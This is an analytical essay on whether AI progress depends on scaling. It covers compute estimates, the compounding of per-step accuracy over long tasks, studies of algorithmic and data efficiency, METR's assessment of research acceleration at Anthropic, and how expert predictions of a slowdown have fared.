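OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but nobody outside the company can fully check the prediction. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no figure for compute. GPT-6.2 Astra has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4.5, as we would expect from a larger training run. Epoch AI was probably right, but the evidence is indirect because better data and methods could have produced some or all of that improvement.

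The training compute of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, is even harder to estimate because Anthropic has published neither that figure nor the model's number of parameters. Outsiders base their estimates on the electricity available to the company. About 300 megawatts can run 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform around 4 × 10^20 operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilization for three months, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4.

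The calculation shows how large a training run Anthropic could have done, and people who cite 10^27 FLOP for Mythos are assuming that Anthropic did one that large. The same reasoning gives a similar figure for OpenAI's Spud. If both estimates are right, Josh You's forecast of no new 10^27 FLOP run until 2027 was too cautious.

Guesses about parameter counts are weaker. Some observers put Mythos at 5 to 10 trillion parameters because they assume companies design a model to fit the memory of the machines that will run it. But a company can spread a model over several machines, or halve the memory the parameters need by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 8. Observers who reason this way disagree even about the size of earlier models such as GPT-5.

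Knowing the size would not tell us how much it contributed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both, with Anthropic adopting it later. The gains would still come from more compute, but not from bigger pretraining runs.

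### How small gains compound

The second argument for scaling is that each improvement, though smaller than the last, can be worth more than its size suggests. Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete before it is more likely than not to have failed.

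Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that it never corrects one. Its chance of completing t steps is p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. Setting this equal to one-half and solving for t gives the task horizon H in steps:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy on each step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
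| 90% | 100 | 7 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 |

Raising accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent adds 62 steps to a model's horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds ten times as many steps, though the improvement in percentage points is only a tenth as large. The horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves. A chart of accuracy would therefore show progress almost stopping in the range where task length grows fastest.

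Results from a coding benchmark called SWE-CoWork illustrate the same effect. According to KIberblick, the best coding agents passed almost two-thirds of the individual tests but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks. An agent with a two-thirds chance of passing each test would pass six independent tests in a row only 9 per cent of the time. A modest improvement on individual tests could therefore greatly increase the number of completed tasks.

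Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They switched reasoning off, so the model had to answer at once.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Within each family, larger models went considerably longer without a mistake than smaller ones, even though they had almost no room to improve on a single step. The gains did not appear to shrink as size increased, but the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes.

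Reasoning made a much bigger difference. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could add no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

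If the formula holds, GPT-5 got about 99.99 per cent of the steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81 per cent. That difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point made the list 18 times longer. However, models with more training compute didn't always do better. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, managed less than a fifth as many steps as GPT-5. The experiments support paying for larger models and longer reasoning, but they give little support to the idea that the model with the biggest pretraining run performs best.

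### When errors are neither independent nor final

Sinha and colleagues found that the formula's assumptions don't hold for real models. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would last 69 turns. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but lasted fewer than 15, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5 per cent. Its accuracy fell as the task went on, so a forecast based on the first turn would have been far too optimistic.

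The researchers found two causes by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When they corrected every previous answer, accuracy was still lower on the hundredth turn than on the first, so length alone makes a conversation harder. When they inserted errors, accuracy fell further. They call this second effect self-conditioning. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the conversation contains its earlier ones, perhaps because pretraining trains it to continue a text in the same manner. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost entirely overcame the problem of length, at least for 100 turns, but their earlier mistakes still made new ones more likely.

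Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not have this weakness, even when all their previous answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They may also have avoided it by working out each turn without consulting their earlier answers. Telling an ordinary model to check its work did not fully solve the problem.

Self-conditioning has little effect on the formula if a single error ruins the task, because later errors don't change the outcome. It matters when a task can tolerate a few mistakes, because the first mistake can lead to enough others to make the result unusable.

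The formula can be too pessimistic when errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model makes 1 error per 1,000 steps on half its tasks and 19 on the other half, an average of 10. If errors were independent and every task had the average rate, the model's success rate would fall to 50 per cent at 69 steps. With this mixture, it falls to 50 per cent at about 115 steps, because the model still completes most of the easy tasks at that length, even though it fails most of the hard ones.

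Correcting mistakes changes the result even more. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 1 error per 1,000 steps remains, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes in the first place. This helps models that can run a program and detect that it fails, but a model writing a novel gets no such signal when a character's motive stops making sense.

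People can make corrections too. If a publisher wants 30 pictures of the same character for a children's book, and an image model draws the character correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 30 are right is only 21 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy it is 74 per cent. But an art director who can spot the bad pictures needs only about 32 attempts on average to get 30 good ones at 95 per cent accuracy, and the better model saves one or two. The compounding argument is therefore strongest for work that nobody checks along the way, and much weaker for work that comes in separate pieces.

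Sinha and colleagues also caution that adding numbers from a list is far simpler than real work, where a model chooses among many actions and several plans may be correct. They regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They add that a model could split a long list into parts and add them separately, but it can't split up a task this way when each step depends on the one before.

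### Falling returns in loss, rising returns in finished work

A model's loss and the amount of work it can finish may change at very different rates. If its errors on each step fall in proportion to its reducible loss, and effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, then the error rate halves every 20 months under the Chinchilla formula. The table shows the results for a model that starts at 10 errors per 1,000 steps, again assuming that errors are independent and never corrected.

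| Months from now | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% success | Chance of finishing a 500-step project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 5 | 138 | 8% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 277 | 29% |
| 60 | 1.25 | 554 | 54% |
| 80 | 0.63 | 1,109 | 73% |

In the first 20 months, the model's error rate falls by 5 per 1,000 steps and its chance of finishing the project rises by about 7 percentage points. In the third 20 months, the error rate falls by only 1.25 per 1,000 steps, but the chance of finishing rises by 25 points. A client who pays only for finished projects would see progress accelerate while the loss curve flattened. After that the gains shrink, because the chance of success can't exceed 100 per cent, and the client would need longer projects to notice further improvement.

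Every row in the table takes 91 times more effective compute than the row above it, so from the second row on, each added unit of compute produces a smaller improvement in both finished projects and loss. Returns rise only when measured per 20 months of growth, and they depend on that growth continuing. If a shortage of money or electricity slows it, the horizon lengthens more slowly too. A developer can still profit if clients pay far more for a finished project than for help with parts of one. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that because employers often pay people for their time, the length of the tasks a model can finish may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on short questions.

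The table also shows the horizon growing much more slowly than it has in METR's tests on software tasks, which measure task length in human working time. The horizon doubles every 20 months in the table, but in the tests it was doubling every 7 months in early 2025 and, according to KIberblick, about every 3.6 months by November 2026. Lower pretraining loss alone can't plausibly explain progress that fast. Most of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and models that catch their own mistakes.

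## Whether progress depends on more hardware

Models have improved on METR's software tasks faster than falling pretraining loss can explain. Some researchers conclude that hardware scaling could slow without slowing AI progress much, because developers keep finding better ways to use the chips they have. Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, is the best-known advocate of this view.

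### Small models that beat giants

In the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that training compute no longer reliably predicts how well a model performs. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which is more than 20 times its size. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Hooker had already used these examples in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), where she also plotted two years of entries to a public leaderboard for open-weight models. The plot showed a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scoring below the best model under that size.

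Hooker credits better data and training methods with improving models. Developers remove duplicate and low-value text, train models on examples of people following instructions, and teach them which answers people prefer. They also let models reason in writing or look things up. These techniques need little extra training compute.

Counting parameters exaggerates the saving, though. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama has 4 per cent of Falcon's parameters but used 19 per cent of its compute. That is still a fivefold saving between models released less than a year apart, although Falcon may have been weak for its size.

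The comparisons also set new small models against old large ones. They show that better methods can reach an existing level of performance with less hardware, but developers can use the same methods on large models too. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 outperformed the 8-billion one. Distillation, one of the techniques on Hooker's list, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so somebody has to build the larger one first.

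Hooker now has a commercial interest in the argument. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports that her company, Adaption Labs, is trying to build models that adapt to each task without expensive retraining. She told Kahn that because the current design was becoming saturated, most developers would not quadruple their models' size every year, and that inference compute gives far more benefit per unit than pretraining compute. Even if she is right, inference also requires chips.

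### Better data or better models

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates improvements in training text from improvements in how models are built and trained, which Hooker groups together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Models trained on different text can't be compared fairly by their loss, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

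The newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newer recipes reduced it only 3.7-fold. The two kinds of gain were largely independent, so a developer could benefit from new data even with an old recipe. The 2019 text consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web, and some used a trained model to select the text most likely to improve performance.

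If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, so the compute needed for a given result halved every 13 months. The usual estimates are faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum essay, lists three that range from six to eight months. Patel and Han tested only public methods, and their largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4, so they may have missed gains that appear at larger scale.

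They warn that their result may not apply to larger models for two other reasons. First, a small model has little capacity, so careful selection of its training text matters a great deal. A large model may do better with a huge, messy collection than with a small, clean one that it has to read dozens of times. Second, many new model designs not only save compute but also prevent failures that would make a very large run impossible, such as numbers growing out of control or memory running out.

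If data is the main source of progress, the limited supply of text threatens algorithmic progress too, because developers can only improve a fixed collection so much by filtering it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they say they have no particular reason to think it will fail.

The coding company Magic reports a much larger saving. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $500,000. It measured loss on its own code, private code from other startups, recent research papers and worked mathematics problems, using a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. On mathematics, the saving over DeepSeek was 127-fold.

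Magic reported these results itself, and they favour the subjects it cares about. It wants to build models that write software and do AI research, and it gives less priority to local news, sport and facts about notable people. Its advantage over the newest models is also smaller. Magic cites evidence that Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, is 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, so Magic's 31-fold saving over K2 on private code implies a saving of about 12-fold over K3.

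After matching DeepSeek, Magic used ten times as much compute on a further run, and its loss on private code fell by 4 per cent. It did not treat efficiency as a replacement for hardware, and it plans to keep scaling.

### Improvements that need a large model

Magic also found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. Other methods save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from using old discoveries on more chips. This is the main objection to the idea that better methods can make up for a shortage of hardware.

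*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

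They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. Extending the curves to typical 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold saving. Adopting Chinchilla's balance of model size and data multiplies that by 3.7, and all other improvements multiply it by a further 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the total comes from the two improvements that depend on scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's balance.

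The extrapolation extends far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. If it holds, though, developers would get less from methods they already know when hardware slows down. They would also find fewer new ones, because a method that only works in large runs looks unpromising in a small test.

An extreme version of the objection counts only the gains that don't depend on scale. Those gains amount to a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, halving the reducible loss with a fixed amount of compute would take about 50 years, compared with four years if methods keep improving threefold a year.

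That is too pessimistic, because developers didn't have to wait for bigger computers to benefit from the transformer. By the same study's estimate, it already reduced the compute needed about 77-fold at the amounts of compute used in 2017. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the 2023 gain was available in 2017.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought makes a similar point about how companies measure their progress in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He accepts the objection but thinks the effect is probably small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. To remove the effect of scale, it would have to train a model with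 the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

If the same correction applied to the industry's threefold annual gain, the gain at fixed compute would be about 2.3-fold a year, and halving the reducible loss would take a little over five years instead of four. The correction is small because the two models in the example are separated by only one year of growth in compute. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which would make the correction even smaller, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

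### Buying performance with longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning and inference compute are the main substitutes for larger pretraining runs. They have brought a roughly tenfold saving in pretraining, and Toby Ord has examined what developers spend to get it.

Reinforcement learning improved the first reasoning models in two ways. The models gave somewhat better answers without writing more, and they could make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in Ord's example. The second effect accounted for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning added only about 1 per cent to the cost of training at the time, but the longer reasoning made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

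Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and answers a billion questions at one cent each, or $10 million in total. Adding reinforcement learning costs a one-time $1 million. If every answer then takes 30 times as much computation, answering the same billion questions costs $300 million, and that total rises with use.

Ord also compared the lines for inference compute and reinforcement learning on OpenAI's charts for o1. Raising the model's score on the mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 per cent took roughly 100 times more inference compute. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same improvement would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord estimated that matching the effect of 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly one GPT generation, would take 1,000 times more inference compute or a million times more reinforcement learning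 compute.

A millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is six tenfold increases. The first two took relatively little compute because they only brought reinforcement learning level with pretraining. The remaining four would require 10,000 times the compute originally used for pretraining. If Ord is right, reinforcement learning gave developers a large one-time gain and can't replace pretraining for long.

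Ord's figures come from early methods and a single contest, so they may underestimate what developers can now achieve. Progress on software tasks sped up in 2026, though his reasoning implies that the easy gains should have been running out by then. His point about the cost of each use is stronger, because even a more efficient reasoning model has to compute every answer.

How much that cost matters depends on the job. If doubling the time a task takes a person doubles its value but more than doubles the compute it needs, AI eventually becomes more expensive than the person as tasks get longer. Much creative work is far from that point. Suppose a machine translation of a novel costs $5 in computation and a translator charges $10,000. Reasoning that takes 100 times as much compute would raise the machine's cost to $500, still a twentieth of the translator's fee. High inference costs therefore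 give translators little protection if longer reasoning produces a better translation.

### What METR found at Anthropic

AI may also speed up the search for better methods. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

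METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined, so it is weaker evidence about writing or design.

The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tailor their models more closely to the tests.

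METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Readers can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on the removed evidence.

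In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That finding would count heavily against the idea that a shortage of chips will soon limit research, but METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

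Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its internal figures. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company's August risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible compared with the uncertainty, but Anthropic had used 2 as its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

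### Whether the gains can feed on themselves

If AI speeds up research and research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson calls this a software-only intelligence explosion. In the models he describes, whether this happens depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and the acceleration fades.

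The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but argues that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down.

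A simple calculation, which is not Naam's own model, shows how much such a weak loop would add to progress. If the loop is five times too weak to sustain itself, each unit of improvement leads to another fifth of a unit, then a twenty-fifth, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …, or 1.25 units, so feedback adds 25 per cent. If the loop is ten times too weak, it adds 11 per cent. To double the pace, it would have to be half as strong as a self-sustaining loop.

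Naam published his estimate in September, six weeks before METR's report, arguing in part that progress showed no sign of accelerating. That argument is now much weaker, at least for Anthropic. METR's central estimate also suggests a stronger loop than Naam's. But a doubled pace is still compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. Naam said he could be wrong and that better data were needed. The loop might also grow stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

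### Chips for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of hardware could also slow the search for better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that gives researchers' labour and experiment compute equal weight:

progress in methods is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute)

If the number of chips stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reasons that because training compute also contributes to capability, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, which takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the figure to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's employees informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from using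 the company's internal models.

Such reports may overstate the gain. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, has examined whether a large increase in the code Anthropic's staff write means an equal increase in research. AI lets them test more ideas, but they may not come up with good ones any more often than before. If every experiment used to take equal amounts of coding and work that AI can't speed up, then even instantaneous coding would at most double the number of experiments they could run. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how well this describes Anthropic.

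The same limit could apply to chips. Cotra's formula allows unlimited labour to make up for a shortage of compute, but an experiment that takes 1,000 GPUs for a week still takes a week on those GPUs even if an AI designs it in a minute. More labour can help researchers choose better experiments and stop bad ones early, though these savings have limits.

Researchers could save more compute if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that scaling laws built from small models are unreliable. Testing takes less compute in some kinds of research than in others. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could improve training data by trying many selections and measuring the results. New network designs are harder to test, because the benefits of the best ones may appear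 only in large runs.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further than Cotra. In its model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. A hardware slowdown would then reduce growth in both training compute and its efficiency.

The table shows how much this dependence matters. It uses the Chinchilla formula, starting from fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold gains from methods. The middle row follows Cotra's equal weighting and assumes that labour and experiment compute have been growing at the same rate. It leaves out any extra labour from AI.

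| How much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute | Time to halve the reducible loss if compute grows 5-fold a year | If it grows 2.5-fold a year | If it stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 months | 27 months | 4 years |
| Half | 20 months | 30 months | 8 years |
| Entirely | 20 months | 35 months | never |

If compute growth slows moderately, it matters little whether better methods depend on more compute. Cutting compute's growth factor in half delays each halving by 7 months if methods improve independently and by 15 months if they depend entirely on compute. If compute stops growing, however, a halving takes four years in the first case and never happens in the second.

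The middle row is the most plausible starting point. OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on compute for research, which would make little sense if researchers could find better methods without it. But the bottom row is too severe, because existing chips could still be used for experiments if their number stopped growing, and better data can help even small models. AI labour could shorten all these times, but METR's evidence comes from a company whose supply of compute was growing quickly. Nobody has observed how much AI speeds up research when the number of chips stays the same.

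## What experts have predicted and how the predictions fared

On 10 November 2026, the twelve experts on Stanford's AI100 panel published *AI Goes Mainstream*, the most prominent recent statement that scaling is running into difficulty. They answered 12 standing questions about AI and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. The first main conclusion that Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* is that developers are reaching limits on data and compute, which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

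The panel argues that good text and affordable compute are in short supply, and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to make up for the shortage. According to the panel's evidence, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, and Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 per cent of American stock market gains in 2025. Yet the panel finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way". Local opposition could further restrict the supply of compute. In the week before the report came out, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

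The first conclusion describes 2024 and 2025 well. OpenAI's main models barely improved on pretraining loss in those years, and most of the progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The conclusion fits 2026 less well, because the loss began to fall again, faster than before. The shortages of text and money that the panel describes could still be real, since a lower loss doesn't increase the supply of either.

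The expectation that models would get smaller is hard to check. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But the leading companies no longer publish their models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell whether the best ones are shrinking.

Constantin's headline is also more pessimistic than the panel. The panel's last conclusion is that few people in 2021 predicted where AI would be in 2026, and that if the current pace holds, the next five years should be just as surprising. None of the 12 conclusions gives a date or a probability for a slowdown, so the panel's forecasts will be hard to grade in 2031. The panel can attribute any progress to smarter algorithms and any stagnation to the limits of scaling.

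### The survey of AI researchers

Skeptics often cite a March 2025 survey as evidence that most researchers agree with them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, conducted it for a study of the field's future by 24 senior researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

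AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people. About a fifth were students, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose robots and other embodied AI. The chapter on embodied AI warns of self-selection bias. If the AGI questions attracted a share in that range, the 76 per cent is a share of only about 150 to 260 people, all of whom had chosen the subject.

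The percentage of people who consider something unlikely is not the probability that it will happen. Suppose the 76 per cent all meant a 30 per cent chance and everyone else meant 60 per cent. The average estimate would be 0.76 × 30 + 0.24 × 60, or 37 per cent. If the doubters meant 5 per cent instead, the average would be 18 per cent, but the reported figure would still be 76 per cent.

A respondent could put the chance at zero without predicting slower progress, because models could improve rapidly for ten years and still lack something that AGI requires. Other answers suggest what many respondents thought was missing. About 62 per cent estimated that at least half the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules. The AAAI researchers also pointed to weak long-term planning, an inability to keep learning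 and the lack of a structured memory for past events. A model with all these weaknesses can still take work from someone who writes product descriptions.

Press coverage narrowed the survey question. TechSpot said it was about adding computing power and data to current models, and reported that researchers saw diminishing returns on the investment. The Decoder's headline mentions only language models. But the question's phrase "current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced in o1 six months earlier. Some respondents may have had those methods in mind, and others only bigger pretraining runs.

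### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the best-known critic of large language models. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that bigger networks would not bring genuine understanding or reliability, that the scaling laws might stop holding, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. It was clearly more capable, and larger pretraining was a major reason. If Marcus was predicting a wall in pretraining, he was wrong within a year. He was closer to right about reliability, since models in 2026 still make mistakes that build up over long tasks.

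In August 2023 Marcus also made a financial forecast, warning that generative AI might be a dud. He argued that companies training similar models on similar data could not keep a technical lead, so they would fight price wars and struggle to make a profit. Marcus (2026) reviewed that forecast on 13 November in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He writes that prices are lower, competition is stronger and profits remain elusive, but concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

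The forecast about prices was good. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition. A price war can hurt OpenAI's investors, but lower prices also make AI more attractive to buyers, such as publishers who use machine translation.

Marcus now thinks the bubble may be bursting, though he says he could be wrong again. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 per cent in six months, Oracle's 35 per cent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 54 per cent. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public, and Marcus thinks it would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. He also thinks Nvidia, under an interim chief executive, may stop financing the companies that buy its chips. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and the slowdown has not yet appeared. At the start of December, Nvidia was still shipping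 its newest system in large numbers.

Marcus's emphasis has changed since 2022. He first argued that the method was the obstacle and that bigger networks would not fix it. In 2026 he accepts that one can argue models are improving, but thinks they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That could be true even if every larger model is better than the last, so the loss curves can't refute it. A market crash would not confirm his earlier claim that the method was the obstacle.

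### The press reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that new models from the leading developers had fallen short of expectations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources said OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, was not consistently better than GPT-4 at programming. Bloomberg's article, republished by TechCentral, attributed this partly to a lack of programming data. It also reported that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost warranted.

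These reports were largely accurate. Orion became GPT-4.5, which disappointed the public when OpenAI released it in February 2025, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. But loss figures that OpenAI published two years later show that GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4, so more compute had produced a better predictor of text, as the scaling laws implied. GPT-4.5 was too expensive and too weak at programming to be a good product.

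Some commentators went further and predicted a general slowdown. Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that the era of explosive growth in AI "may be coming to an end". In the Bloomberg article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expected models to keep improving but said the recent fast pace "just wasn't sustainable".

Progress sped up instead, by Epoch AI's measure. Programming, where Orion had been weak, improved especially quickly. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026).

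Most of this acceleration came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, not from larger pretraining runs. People who said in late 2024 that bigger pretraining runs were no longer the best use of money were right for more than a year. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* recalls its author's December 2023 guess that scaling up conventional language models was starting to bring diminishing returns. That guess also holds up well for the same period. Those who concluded that AI as a whole would slow down were wrong. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made a better prediction in the Bloomberg article, saying that developers might need "different training approaches".

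Programming was an easy case for those approaches because a computer can test whether a program works. It can't test a short story that way, so the failure of the 2024 slowdown forecasts is weaker evidence about AI's progress in writing fiction.

### Ilya Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever's doubts attracted attention because he had been one of the leading advocates of scaling. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and started Safe Superintelligence. That November he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of discovery.

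This was a fair description of OpenAI's main models at the time, but their plateau ended in early 2026. If gw is right that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up pretraining and then solved the problem, Sutskever mistook one company's difficulties for a limit of the method. Better data may also have helped end the plateau, in which case he was partly right that developers needed new ideas.

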